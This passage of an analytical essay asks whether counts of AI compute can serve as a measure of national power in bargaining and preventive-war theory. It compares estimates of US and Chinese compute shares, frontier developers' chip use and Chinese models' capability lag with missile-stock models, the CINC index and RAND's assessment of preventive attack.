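The same report implies that China had acquired about 1.2 million H100-equivalents legally. Adding the smuggled chips raises its share of the world total to about 9 per cent, with an interval of roughly 7 to 14 per cent. At the top of that range, China would have smuggled more compute than it acquired legally. The newsletter ChinaTalk had earlier estimated a lower figure of 452,000 smuggled H100-equivalents, mainly because it assumed that fewer of Nvidia's newest chips had been smuggled in.

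A count by location gives a similar result. Epoch AI's October 2026 analysis of customs and production data found that 72 per cent of the AI compute sold since 2022 had ended up in the United States and about 10 per cent in China. Epoch's *Geopolitics of AI* summarises this work and reports a discrepancy that shows why trade records are useful. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

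China's share of the world's AI compute also looks larger when analysts measure power instead of operations. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast*, written to support a scenario about Europe's future, puts that share at 11.5 per cent in gigawatts but only about 5 per cent in H100-equivalents, because Chinese chips need more power for the same work.

Huawei's data centre at Horinger, in Inner Mongolia, illustrates the difference. It has 170 megawatts of power for its computers and computing capacity equal to about 81,000 H100s, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* (2026). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has 946 megawatts. Horinger has 18 per cent of that power, but Epoch AI estimates that it has only 7 per cent of Colossus 2's computing capacity. A megawatt at Colossus 2 supports roughly two and a half times as much computing as one at Horinger, which is close to the ratio between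 China's two shares. The three largest sites in Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026) are all American.

The highest figure for China's share of AI compute, 15 per cent, comes from *Trends in AI Supercomputers* (2025), which used public information to measure the performance of a sample of large computing clusters. Visuals for Humans' *Compute Power by Geography* used a later version of the dataset, limited to the 482 clusters with a confirmed location and performance, and got 10.8 per cent. Such samples can understate or overstate China's share. Chinese owners have reasons to hide their clusters, and the Federal Reserve (2026) treats the Chinese data as a lower bound. But a sample that misses many American clusters makes China's share look too large. Even Epoch AI's newer survey of 86 data centres accounts for only 44 per cent of the world's AI compute,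 according to its *AI data centers*.

| What is counted | China's share |
|---|---|
| Chips that Chinese companies own legally, in H100-equivalents | just over 5% |
| The same, plus smuggled chips | about 9% (7–14%) |
| Chips by destination since 2022 | about 10% |
| Located clusters, later sample | 10.8% |
| Power in gigawatts | 11.5% |
| Clusters, 2025 sample | 15% |

None of these figures measures how much compute Chinese companies rent abroad. ByteDance, which owns TikTok, rents chips from Oracle, and ownership counts attribute those chips to Oracle. As of early 2026, American export rules generally allowed such rentals. Renting gives Chinese developers more compute, but the US government could cut off that access, which it can't do with chips already in China.

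A figure of 9 or 10 per cent seems the most reasonable for comparing the two countries' present computing power. The 5 per cent figure leaves out chips that China almost certainly has, and gigawatts are a better measure of its power supply than of its computing power. Even at 15 per cent, the United States would be about five times ahead.

The gap may widen. Epoch AI expects Huawei to produce less than 4 per cent as much AI compute as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps about 1 per cent as much in 2028 if it can't get foreign memory chips. It estimates that by 2028 Nvidia will have 11 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory (the fast memory that AI chips need) as Huawei and will get 9 times as much computing out of each gigabyte, which together would give Nvidia about 100 times as much compute.

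Export policy could change China's share of AI compute faster than Chinese factories could. According to the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit*, if the United States sold China three million H200s (an Nvidia chip about as fast as the H100 at arithmetic) in 2026, China would get more compute from them than it could make for itself until 2028 or 2029. If the world's stock of AI compute triples in 2026, as it did in 2025, those chips would be about 5 per cent of it. These sales could therefore add about as much to China's share as all the compute it had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

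### Owning chips and using them

The companies that own the most chips are not always the ones that build the most capable models. OpenAI and Anthropic rent almost all of their hardware, OpenAI mainly from Microsoft, Oracle and CoreWeave, and Anthropic mainly from Amazon and Google. Google and Meta have their own frontier laboratories, but these share the parent company's chips with advertising systems and, in Google's case, with outside customers.

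Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) estimated how much compute five American developers were using in December 2025 for research, training and inference (running finished models for users).

| Developer | Median estimate, H100-equivalents | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million |
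| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million |
| SpaceXAI (formerly xAI) | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million |

OpenAI's compute figure is among the more certain ones because the company has disclosed the power capacity of its data centres. DeepMind's figure is much less certain, and DeepMind may have had more compute than OpenAI.

The five medians add up to 6.1 million H100-equivalents. New chips take weeks or months to install, so only about 16 million of the 20 million H100-equivalents sold were probably running at the end of 2025. On that basis, the five developers used about 38 per cent of the world's working AI compute. Epoch AI, which published the 16 million estimate, calls its figures for individual developers tentative but is fairly confident that the five together used less than half. The rest went to smaller developers, to people running freely available models,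 and to uses such as choosing which posts to show on Instagram.

The concentration index is 0.22 if we count only the compute that the five developers use. Five equal developers would score 0.20, so compute is spread fairly evenly among them. OpenAI had less than three times as much compute as SpaceXAI, the smallest of the five. Chinese companies had legally acquired about as much compute in total as Anthropic was using. Epoch AI (2026) has not yet published comparable estimates for individual Chinese developers.

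The frontier developers' share of the world's AI compute is likely to grow. OpenAI quadrupled its compute in both 2024 and 2025, while the world's total tripled in 2025. In an illustration by Epoch AI, OpenAI and Anthropic together start with 20 per cent of the total, and their compute quadruples each year while the world's triples. Their share would grow by a third each year, doubling in about two and a half years and passing 80 per cent in five. Epoch AI doubts that the developers can keep quadrupling their compute each year once they can no longer take over chips from others.

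Renting also makes a developer's position easier to change than that of a factory or an army. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to $15 billion a year for the whole of Colossus 1 and part of Colossus 2, both built by a direct competitor. Epoch AI now lists SpaceXAI as the owner of Colossus 1 and Anthropic as its user. A competitor that rents out its chips may later want them back, so a developer's compute on a given date is a poor guide to what it could count on in a crisis.

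### Capability is more even than compute

If compute alone determined capability, Chinese models would be years behind American ones. On the legal count, American companies owned about 15 times as much compute as Chinese companies at the end of 2025. With the world's stock of compute tripling every year, that gap equals about two and a half years of growth. The location figures put the ratio at about seven to one, which is still a gap of nearly two years.

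The measured lag in models is much shorter. On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, the best Chinese models trailed the American frontier by an average of seven months between 2023 and the end of 2025, with the gap ranging from four to fourteen months. Every model at the frontier in that period was American.

Open-weight models, which anyone can download, also tend to follow the frontier closely. In October 2025 the same index put them about three months behind on average, whereas a comparison Epoch published in November 2024 had put them about a year behind. The two studies measured different things, and neither number is strong evidence on its own. Open-weight models were closer to the frontier than Chinese ones, even though Chinese developers had by then released many of the best open-weight models, probably because the average also includes earlier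 American models, such as Meta's Llama.

More recent judgements are less precise. In May 2026 Epoch AI described open-weight models like DeepSeek's as "not too far behind in quality", and it counts the leading Chinese laboratories among developers that are globally competitive despite having fewer resources. The Council on Foreign Relations says that China is behind and that more American chips would help it catch up. These views are compatible, because China could be only a few months behind and still be short of chips.

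Compute is also an imperfect guide to which American companies have the most capable models. Google owns more of it than anyone, but in the spring of 2026 its lab DeepMind seemed to be behind OpenAI and Anthropic at agentic coding, in which a model writes and tests software largely on its own. Meta had nearly as much compute as Anthropic at the end of 2025 but was still spending heavily to catch up.

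Capability spreads more easily than hardware because researchers publish methods, change employers and study each other's models, and because anyone with enough chips can run an open-weight model without paying to train it. Income is more concentrated than capability. Epoch AI reports that China's six leading AI companies together earn about 10 per cent of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI, which is much more in line with China's share of compute than with the small gap in model capability. A country whose models are seven months behind may therefore have a best system almost as capable as the leader's, but be able to serve far fewer people and spend far less on its next system.

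### The strongest systems may be less evenly spread

All these comparisons use models that outsiders can test. A developer may have a stronger model that it has not released, so release dates can be a poor guide to when it first had a capability. The true lag between two developers is the public lag, plus the time the leader holds its model before release, minus the time the follower holds its own. If the public lag is seven months, the leader waits five months and the follower waits one, the true lag is eleven months. If the follower waits longer than the leader, the true lag is shorter than the public lag.

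The leaders may be further ahead in unreleased work than in released models. OpenAI divided its compute about evenly between research and inference in 2025, so if the split still held in December, it had close to 0.9 million H100-equivalents for research alone. That is about three-quarters of all the compute China had legally acquired. Epoch AI calculates that a developer with 1 million H100-equivalents could train dozens of models on the scale of GPT-4, OpenAI's leading model of 2023, at once. In 2024 OpenAI used most of its research compute for experiments rather than the final training of released models. A rival with far less compute can copy a proven method, but it can't try as many new ones.

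A laboratory's compute use is only indirect evidence of its internal capability, since a great deal of compute can also go to experiments that fail. A rival government can test a public model and estimate how many chips are in Tennessee, but it can't learn from either what OpenAI or Anthropic is running internally.

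## Can compute take the place of weapons in the theory?

Bargaining models of war depend on *p*, a state's chance of winning if it fights. A government can roughly estimate *p* by counting a rival's missiles, because missiles are used directly in the fighting. Chips affect *p* less directly. They must first be used to build capable AI systems, those systems must then make the country stronger militarily or economically, and that strength must improve its chances in an actual conflict. A country can have a large lead at one of these steps and lose most of it at the next.

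### Turning resources into a chance of winning

Economists have a well-developed theory of the last step, based on contest success functions, which are formulas that turn two rivals' resources into each one's chance of winning. *Economics of Conflict*, an overview of the field, calls them "technologies of conflict" and compares them to the production functions that relate a factory's inputs to its output. Skaperdas describes one way to derive them, in which each side's result depends on both effort and luck, and the side with the better result wins.

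*Conflict and rent-seeking success functions* (Hirshleifer, 1989) compares two families of these formulas. Suppose the leader has resources *L* and the follower has *F*. In the ratio form, the leader's chance of winning is *L*ᵐ/(*L*ᵐ + *F*ᵐ), where *m* sets how much an advantage in resources matters. In the difference form, it is 1/(1 + *e*^(−*k*(*L* − *F*))), where *k* plays the same role. Both formulas give rivals with equal resources an even chance.

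Under the ratio form, a side with no resources loses everything. Hirshleifer expected this form to apply on an idealised battlefield, where the terrain is uniform, both sides are fully informed and weapons never lose their effectiveness. He thought the difference form, under which a side with no resources keeps some chance of winning or some share of the prize, suited messier conflicts, in which the weaker side has refuges, information is poor and the winner gets tired or distracted. As *m* becomes very large, the ratio form turns into the Lanchester equations of combat, in which the larger force always wins.

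The table shows the effect of a 10-to-1 lead in compute under each formula. For the difference form, *k* is 0.1 per million H100-equivalents, a value chosen only for illustration.

| Formula | Leader's compute | Follower's compute | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, *m* = 0.5 | any | a tenth as much | 76% |
| Ratio, *m* = 1 | any | a tenth as much | 91% |
| Ratio, *m* = 3 | any | a tenth as much | 99.9% |
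| Difference | 1 million | 0.1 million | 52% |
| Difference | 10 million | 1 million | 71% |
| Difference | 100 million | 10 million | 99.99% |

Under the difference form, the same ratio of chips can mean near-parity or dominance, depending on the total number of chips. If both sides start with the holdings in the fifth row and triple them every year, the ratio stays the same, but the leader's chance rises from 71 per cent to 94 per cent after one year and 99.97 per cent after two.

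The two forms also have different implications for whether rivals can stay at peace. Suppose two sides can spend money on a contest, but neither has spent anything yet. Under the ratio form, a side that spends a single dollar wins the whole prize, so the peace can't last. Under the difference form, the dollar improves its chances only slightly. In Hirshleifer's example, *k* is 0.04 and the prize is worth 100. The first dollar raises a side's expected winnings by exactly one dollar, so neither side has a reason to start. If the prize were worth more than 100, the peace would break down. The difference form is therefore little reassurance to anyone who expects superintelligence to be an enormous prize.

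A weaker or less interested side may also give up. In Hirshleifer's example, winning is worth 400 to one rival and 100 to the other. Under the difference form, the first spends about 66 and the second spends nothing but still gets a 6.7 per cent share, worth 6.7. Under the ratio form with *m* at 1, the first would spend 64 and the second 16, and the second would win a fifth of the time, for a net gain of only 4. Giving up can be the better choice for the side that cares less, provided that the winner can't take everything.

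Rivals in AI know little about each other's systems, and the weaker one has refuges, including its own territory and perhaps its own nuclear weapons. These conditions favour the difference form. But a formula that depends on the absolute number of chips is odd when that number triples every year, so its input should probably be capability instead.

### When capability rises with the logarithm of compute

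Capability seems to rise much more slowly than compute. *AI and International Security*, a paper from OpenAI (Pruet, Makanju and colleagues, 2026), reports that developers built the largest current models with more than ten billion times as much compute as the largest models of 2010, and that performance improved steadily as compute grew. Ten billion is ten tenfold increases, and if each added about the same amount of capability, then capability rises with the logarithm of compute, and a 10-to-1 lead in compute is worth one of those ten steps. This is only an approximation, since algorithms also improved over the same period.

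Suppose the leader trains a model with 10²⁷ operations and the follower trains one with 10²⁶. If we measure capability by the exponent, the leader scores 27 and the follower 26. The ratio form with *m* at 1 then gives the leader a 51 per cent chance of winning, compared with 91 per cent if we use compute itself.

The 51 per cent figure means little, however, because the scale has no natural zero. An analyst who started counting at 10²⁵ would score the same two models at 2 and 1 and give the leader a 67 per cent chance. One who started at 10²⁶ would score them at 1 and 0 and give the leader a 100 per cent chance. The ratio form works for soldiers because a country can have zero soldiers, but nobody knows what it would mean for a model to have zero capability.

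The difference form doesn't have this problem, because the leader is one step ahead wherever the count begins. In this form, *k* measures how much a one-step lead helps in a conflict.

| Value of one tenfold step (*k*) | Leader's chance of winning |
|---|---|
| 0.2 | 55% |
| 1 | 73% |
| 5 | 99.3% |

Taking logarithms therefore doesn't shrink a lead by itself. The difference form applied to the logarithm of compute is equivalent to the ratio form applied to compute, with *m* equal to *k* divided by 2.3. The disagreement between near-parity and dominance is entirely about how much a given gap in capability changes the chance of winning, which nobody has measured.

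The exchange rate may also be uneven. Pruet and colleagues contrast a world in which AI improves gradually as resources increase with one in which it improves abruptly. Between them is "spiky" AI, which is extraordinary in a few narrow areas, such as cyber operations. One of their examples of abrupt improvement is planning that involves traps, which are moves that look attractive until one looks far enough ahead. They say that rearranging an army's supply lines often involves such traps.

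Suppose every decision offers ten options and a planner checks all of them. Ten times as much compute then lets it look one decision further ahead. If the leader can see eight decisions ahead and the follower seven, a trap eight decisions deep will always catch the follower but never the leader. A trap five deep will catch neither, and one twelve deep will catch both. The leader's extra compute therefore makes a difference only in the first case.

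Compute also matters after a model is trained. A state with ten times as many chips as its rival can run ten times as many copies of the same model, or let each copy reason for longer about a problem. Its model might therefore be only one step better than its rival's, while its capacity to run that model is ten times greater. That capacity would help in searching millions of lines of software for flaws, but outwitting an enemy commander might depend more on the model's quality.

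### From capable AI to national power

Pruet and colleagues interviewed senior figures from national security and economics about how asymmetries in compute affect asymmetries in power. In its simplest form, their question is whether a nation with ten times the AI compute of an adversary can make scientific discoveries decisively faster, and they do not claim to know the answer. The paper's caution is more credible because OpenAI has a commercial interest in governments treating AI as a source of national power.

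Some of the paper's evidence favours the leader. The first developers to reach important thresholds have been those that used enormous amounts of compute, and models have tended to improve at mathematics, coding and writing at the same time. If that continues, whoever reaches one threshold first will reach many first. But many groups are not far behind, and better algorithms have also brought very fast progress.

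The scale of spending on AI could make it militarily important even if its developers never build a weapon. The US Department of Defense planned to spend about $140 billion on research, development and testing in 2025. Private investment in AI in the United States exceeded $100 billion in 2024, and the largest cloud companies were spending several times that on AI infrastructure in 2025. Pruet and colleagues think private spending on advanced AI may now exceed the military research budget of nearly every country. They also point out that civilian technology has changed the balance of power before. The marine chronometer, a commercial instrument that let ships work out their longitude, put distant countries within reach of European navies.

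Experts disagree about how much AI will speed up science. Microsoft's chief executive hopes to compress the next 250 years of chemistry and materials science into 25. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan warn that AI could slow science down if researchers keep wrong theories longer because those theories yield good predictions.

Even much faster research might have only a modest effect on military power. A weapon might take four years to design and six to test and manufacture. If AI makes design ten times faster and changes nothing else, the weapon takes 6.4 years instead of ten, a cut of 36 per cent. Instant design would cut the total by only 40 per cent.

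Manufacturing is also where the leader in AI may be weakest. The Atlantic Council, a think tank, argues that industrial capacity still limits economic and military power, and cites China's lead in mining and refining rare earths and in producing permanent magnets and batteries. Every munition depends on such materials. A country with seven to fifteen times its rival's compute could still need the rival's magnets to build what its AI designed.

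Armed forces also have to learn to use AI. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy, told Pruet and colleagues that AI's military impact depends mainly on how well the military absorbs it. He compared a force that can't absorb the technology to someone at a feast with their jaw wired shut. According to War on the Rocks, the Pentagon missed its own deadline for initial demonstrations of its AI projects. The Pentagon could test its older AI systems once because they do one task and stay fixed, but generative models do many tasks and keep changing. The article also reports that frontier models made up answers to between 27 and 85 per cent of short factual questions on the HalluLens benchmark.

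SCSP's *AI Potential Impact on the Army Officer Corps*, an analysis from an American think tank, suggests that AI may matter more to combat troops in war than in peace. It ranks infantry officers last of 131 specialties for exposure to AI, with 25 per cent of their garrison work exposed. But its score for the importance of identifying objects and events in their work rises from 1.88 in peacetime to 6.35 in wartime. Peacetime experience may therefore lead a government to underestimate what AI would do for its army, or for its enemy's.

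A lead in AI could also fail to increase a country's power. CNAS's *Superpowers and AGI*, a 2026 report from a Washington think tank, offers a framework for how the United States or China might gain or lose power as AGI arrives. Pruet and colleagues write that one way to lose power is to invest too much in the wrong kind of AI and fall behind nations that spent their money better. They estimate that the United States has more than five million GPUs dedicated to AI, enough to produce in a single day several times as much text as all the books ever written. As of February 2026, they wrote, output on that scale had not changed the foundations of national power. They suggest that either the models weren't good enough yet or people hadn't learned how to use them, much as early factory owners used electricity only to replace their central source of mechanical power.

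### A warning from an older proxy

Political scientists have used a proxy for power before, the CINC index, and it has not worked well. The index averages a country's share of six world totals. *Not All Bonds Are Created Equal* (2025), a study of militarised disputes, lists them as military personnel, military spending, iron and steel production, energy consumption, total population and urban population. To compare two states, researchers usually divide one state's score by the sum of both scores. This capability ratio is Hirshleifer's ratio form with *m* set to 1.

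In *Prediction, Proxies, and Power*, Carroll and Kenkel (2019) tested whether the ratio predicts who wins militarised disputes and found it "barely better than random guessing". They then used machine learning to build a new measure from the same underlying data, and it predicted outcomes better by an order of magnitude. When they put the new measure into 18 earlier studies that had controlled for power, it usually improved the fit, both on the data used to build each statistical model and on data held back to test it.

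The six ingredients therefore contained useful information, but the formula that combined them lost most of it. Similarly, a count of chips might be a good ingredient and still predict very little once an analyst has turned it into a ratio.

A poor proxy can also distort conclusions about what causes war. Carroll and Kenkel repeated a 2008 study by Reed and colleagues with the new measure and got a different result. Conflict was always most likely when the state with the fewest benefits had a preponderance of power. This is close to what Powell's model predicts, and it supports his view better than the older statistics did.

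A study's design can change the answer even when the measure of power stays the same. *The Balance of Power and War* analyses militarised confrontations between 1816 and 2014 in two ways, using CINC both times. The analysis of which state starts a confrontation suggests that stronger states are more dangerous, while the analysis of whether a pair of states has one at all suggests that unequal pairs are safer. Both results could be true if stronger states start most confrontations but unequal pairs have fewer of them. In both analyses, the balance of power makes a negligible difference to the predicted risk.

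Carroll and Kenkel could correct the old measure because they had data on two centuries of disputes. Frontier AI has never decided the outcome of a war, so analysts have no record from which to estimate *m* or *k* for compute. They have to assume a value, and the worked examples show that the assumption can determine the result.

### Chips and warheads compared

Intriligator and Brito's missile-stock model assumes that missiles belong to the country that counts them, keep their value, and can destroy other missiles. Chips differ from missiles in at least seven ways, and each affects a different assumption.

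| Property of AI chips | Assumption of the missile-stock model that fails |
|---|---|
| Most do civilian work | The whole stock is available in a crisis |
| Their users often rent them | Each country controls the stock it relies on |
| They lose value quickly | A given number gives the same security next year |
| Better algorithms can replace them | Each unit has a known and fixed effect |
| Thieves can copy the models they produce | A stock changes only when someone builds or destroys weapons |
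| Outsiders can see the buildings but not the results | Each side knows what the other can do |
| They cannot strike back | Whatever survives an attack can retaliate |

**Civilian use and rental.** A missile crew can launch within minutes, but a government that wanted to use the chips Meta runs to select Instagram videos would first have to take them, install military software and find people to operate it. Pruet and colleagues propose measuring this delay, which they call Compute Mobilization Latency, from the policy decision until the capacity is online. If the leader has 10 million H100-equivalents but can mobilise only a tenth of them during a crisis, a follower that can mobilise all of its 1 million has just as much compute available for that crisis. Rented chips make the count even less reliable because their owner may take them back.

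**Depreciation.** A lead in compute depends more on continued spending than a lead in weapons does. The Minuteman III missile has been in American service since 1970. Chips also keep working for years, but rivals keep buying newer and faster ones. With the world's stock of compute tripling each year, a country that owned 10 per cent of it and bought nothing more would own about 3 per cent after a year and 1 per cent after two. If a leader with a 10-to-1 advantage stopped buying, a follower that kept tripling its stock each year would catch up in about 25 months.

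**Better algorithms.** *Algorithmic Progress in Language Models*, a 2024 study from Epoch AI, estimated that the compute needed to reach a given level of performance had halved about every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen. The study covered models from 2012 to 2023, so the rate today may be different. If compute needs halved every eight months, a follower with a tenth of the leader's compute could match the leader's present model in about 27 months without adding compute, with a range of 17 to 47 months. If it also tripled its compute every year, it would need about 13 months. With the same growth, a follower with a seventh of the leader's compute would need about 11 months, not far from the seven-month average lag of Chinese models. The leader's models would also improve in the meantime.

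Algorithms can also widen a gap if the leader keeps its best ones secret. Hirshleifer noted that one can multiply each side's resources by a coefficient for their effectiveness. Under the ratio form with *m* at 1, a 10-to-1 lead gives the leader a 91 per cent chance. If the leader's methods are three times as efficient as the follower's, the lead counts as 30 to 1 and the chance rises to 97 per cent, but if the follower's are three times as efficient, the lead counts as about 3.3 to 1 and the chance falls to 77 per cent. Anyone counting chips from outside would see a 10-to-1 lead in both cases.

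**Theft.** A spy who steals the plans for a missile still has to build the missile, but a stolen copy of a trained model works as well as the original. The model is a file of numbers, called weights. A trillion weights, stored at one byte each, take up one terabyte, which fits on a portable drive. Theft would erase the leader's advantage in quality as soon as the thief got the model running, but the leader could still run more copies. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips could run only a tenth as many. Theft therefore helps a follower most where one excellent system is enough.

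**Visibility.** Missiles on submarines are hard to find, but tests showed everyone what their warheads could do. AI reverses this, which is worse for stability. A large data centre can't move and is visible from space, so a rival would know where to strike, but it couldn't see the capability inside and so wouldn't know whether it had a reason to. Pruet and colleagues warn that advances made within a small data centre could be essentially impossible for an adversary to observe.

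The model's most damaging flaw is its assumption that whatever survives an attack can be used to retaliate. This is true of missiles, but surviving chips can only resume computing. Suppose the leader has ten times the follower's compute and the follower destroys nine-tenths of it. The two are now equal in compute, and the leader can't use its remaining chips to punish the follower. It has to retaliate with its ordinary forces, so its ability to deter an attack depends on weapons that a count of compute leaves out.

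The attacker doesn't use its own chips as the model assumes either. In the missile duel, a country needs more missiles as its rival's arsenal grows, because the rival's missiles are the threat. Data centres are threatened by bombs and sabotage, and a rival with hardly any AI could have plenty of both. The closest an attacker comes to using chips against other chips is running an AI system that breaks into computers, but there is no fixed rate at which one chip destroys another. Unlike extra missiles in separate silos, extra chips at the same site don't make a country safer. Epoch AI's figures imply that Colossus 2 alone has more than a million H100-equivalents, about as many as China had legally acquired by the end of 2025.

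Compute is a poor substitute for missiles in a model of retaliation. It is much more like the steel and energy in the CINC index, which help a country become powerful over time but don't protect it from attack.

### The case for counting compute

Compute has a large advantage over the alternatives because people can count it. Nobody has a good unit for the quality of a country's researchers or data, and a laboratory can hide a new algorithm in one employee's notebook. Chips are physical objects, and making, selling and powering them leaves records. The estimates of China's share of compute differ widely, but they all put the United States far ahead.

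Chips also come through a narrow supply chain. One Dutch company, ASML, sells all the extreme-ultraviolet machines that print the finest circuits. One Taiwanese company, TSMC, manufactures most of the world's advanced AI chips, and three companies supply nearly all the high-bandwidth memory. An outsider who knows what these few firms produce can estimate the maximum number of chips in existence, even if it can't trace every one. This is also why proposals to verify limits on AI often start with chips.

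A chip can do only one job at a time, whereas any number of people can use the same algorithm or a copied model. Compute is therefore harder to share or steal than the other ingredients of AI, and a rival that takes methods and models can use them only as widely as its supply of chips allows.

Analysts can also estimate when a given amount of compute will be available because, as Pruet and colleagues point out, technology and economics limit how fast it can grow. They cite an Epoch AI model in which world productivity doubles in three years if AGI needs a training run 2,500 times larger than any so far. If the largest training runs keep growing four- or fivefold a year, they will reach that size in roughly five or six years. The estimate of what AGI needs could be badly wrong, but analysts can at least check whether compute is growing as fast as expected.

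Pruet and colleagues suggest tracking National Inference Compute, the sustained rate at which a country can produce AI output of a given quality. This would be a better measure than a chip count because it accounts for slow chips and efficient algorithms. But to use it, a government would have to know the quality of its rival's best models, including those the rival has never released.

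## Does a growing AI lead invite preventive attack?

A state that expects to fall further behind each year has a reason to fight early. The American lead in compute seems likely to grow, and a rival that can't see what American laboratories run internally may assume their lead in capability is growing too. A settlement would still leave both countries better off than a war would. But the side that is getting stronger would have to honour it later, when it could gain more by breaking it.

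### Why a rising state's promises may not be enough

Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, worked out when a shift in power leads to war between governments that have no secrets from each other. Suppose a rising state and a declining state divide benefits worth 1 this year and 1 next year. If they fight now, the winner takes both years' benefits, less a tenth destroyed by the fighting. The rising state has a 0.2 chance of winning a war this year and the declining state has a 0.8 chance, so the declining state expects 0.8 × 2 × 0.9, or 1.44, from attacking at once.

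A declining state that waits can get at most 1 this year, and only if the rising state concedes everything. Next year it must leave the rising state at least as much as that state could get by fighting.

| Shift in power | Rising state's chance of winning next year | What it can insist on next year | Declining state's best total without war | Declining state's total if it attacks now |
|---|---|---|---|---|
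| Slow | 0.4 | 0.36 | 1.64 | 1.44 |
| Fast | 0.8 | 0.72 | 1.28 | 1.44 |

The declining state does better to wait under the slow shift but attacks under the fast one, even though neither state has misjudged anything. The rising state expects only 0.36 from that war, so it would rather concede all of this year's benefits and promise half of next year's, which would give the declining state 1.5 and leave itself 0.5. But next year the rising state will be able to get 0.72 by fighting, so it will not settle for 0.5, and both states already know this.

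The speed of a shift matters as well as its size. Suppose the benefits last six years and the rising state's chance of winning still goes from 0.2 to 0.8. If the whole rise comes after the first year, the declining state can get at most 1 in that year and 0.28 in each of the other five, for a total of 2.4, compared with an expected 4.32 from attacking at once. If the rise comes in equal yearly steps, a peaceful deal can give the declining state about 4.42, which is more than it expects from attacking. Under this deal, it takes everything for two years and then a share that shrinks to 0.28 by the sixth. The rising state never gains by breaking the deal, because it can always get at least as much by waiting as by fighting.

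Under Powell's general condition, war follows when the rising state's expected gain from fighting grows in a single period by more than the surplus from peace. That surplus is what there is to divide minus what the two sides could secure by force. For states that care about the distant future almost as much as the present, a jump of about 0.11 in the chance of winning is enough if war destroys a tenth of the benefits. If war destroys three-tenths, the jump must be about 0.43. In the two-year example, the jump must be 0.42 even for the less destructive war, because this year's concessions cover half of everything at stake.

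Powell's argument also recasts conflict over indivisible prizes as a commitment problem, and a lead in AI may turn out to be such a prize. Two states could draw lots for it with the same odds as a war and avoid the losses from fighting, but nobody could make the loser accept the result. A state that lost a draw for superintelligence would have more reason than most losers to keep building it.

He also describes how expensive deterrence can lead to war even when power isn't shifting. Suppose two equal states each hold half of the benefits, and war would again destroy a tenth. Each expects 0.45 a year from fighting and 0.5 from peace, before paying for deterrence. If either has to spend more than 0.05 a year to deter the other, and could stop spending after a victory, it does better to fight. An AI race that absorbed a growing share of national income might eventually give the side less able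 to afford it the same reason to fight.

In all these calculations, winning a war removes the rival for good. Leventoğlu and Slantchev (2007), in *The Armed Peace*, object that the theory does not explain how fighting solves the commitment problem. This objection is serious for AI because an air strike on data centres would leave the rival government in place and free to rebuild, so the attacker would gain only time. In the six-year example with the sudden rise, a year's delay is worth 0.72 to the declining state, the difference between holding everything and holding 0.28. The strike makes sense only if the attacker's combined losses from the strike and the rival's reply are less than 0.72, and the attacker might face the same decision again a year later.

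### Secret investments and mistaken attacks

Powell's rising state grows stronger whatever it decides, as when one economy expands faster than another. Alexandre Debs and Nuno Monteiro (2014) pointed out in *Known Unknowns* that most large and rapid shifts in power come from military investments, which a state can choose not to make. If its rival would see the investment immediately, the threat of preventive war is enough to deter the state from investing, so the rival has no reason to attack.

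This works less well when a state can invest in secret and reveal the result only when it is too late for a rival to stop it. The rival knows the state is tempted to do this, so it may attack without conclusive evidence. Suppose a secret weapons programme would lower the rival's payoff by 0.3 if it succeeded, and a preventive attack would lower it by 0.1. The attack is worthwhile if the rival thinks the chance that the programme exists is more than one in three.

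Now suppose the rival starts out thinking there is an even chance that a programme exists. Its spies would discover 40 per cent of real programmes, and they have found nothing. That lowers the chance to 37.5 per cent, but the rival still attacks, and five times out of eight there is nothing to destroy. If the spies would have discovered 60 per cent of real programmes, finding nothing would lower the chance to about 29 per cent, and the rival would hold off. Better intelligence prevents an attack here because finding nothing is then stronger evidence that no programme exists. Debs and Monteiro applied their argument to the American invasion of Iraq in 2003, after which inspectors found no active nuclear programme.

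AI programmes are partly visible. American companies have built their data centres in the open, and no rival has bombed the sites on American soil to stop them. In Debs and Monteiro's terms, rivals either don't expect those data centres to shift power very much or think an attack would do them too much harm. The hidden part is more worrying, because a government that promised not to develop superintelligence could break its promise with a new algorithm and computers it already owned, and a rival that found no evidence of this might still fear it.

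AI also differs from a weapons programme in who invests. A government can cancel a bomb programme, but it may be unable or unwilling to stop private companies from buying chips they use mostly for ordinary business. To the extent that it can't, the shift in power is more like economic growth, and the threat of a preventive attack would have less effect on it.

### The RAND assessment

The fullest application of this theory to AI is *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, by Burdette and Demelash (2025) of RAND. They leave aside whether AGI is technically likely and ask how its arrival would affect international stability.

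Their framework has four variables, which Clark (2025), in *Import AI 430*, a newsletter by one of the founders of Anthropic, quotes in full:

1. the characteristics of the expected shift in power
2. how well different preventive strategies would work
3. what those strategies would cost
4. how far leaders think that conflict with the rival is inevitable, including "excessive coercive demands once it is stronger"

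Burdette and Demelash find that a preventive attack is most likely when leaders believe AGI will bring explosive economic growth and decisive military advantages, especially if they also expect the change to be rapid and the first state to keep its advantage. Such leaders might consider an attack worthwhile if they think they can carry it out without starting a general war.

After working through three scenarios, Burdette and Demelash still judge that the probability of war is low in absolute terms. They think a preventive war is more likely to be fought to preserve a monopoly on AGI than to prevent one. The retitled version of the paper, *Evaluating the Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced AI*, keeps both conclusions. Burdette and three colleagues also included preventive war in *Six Ways AI Could Cause the Next Big War, and Why It Probably Won't* (2025). According to RAND's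 summary, they expect the usual restraints to hold, including nuclear deterrence and leaders' tendency to manage crises instead of escalating them.

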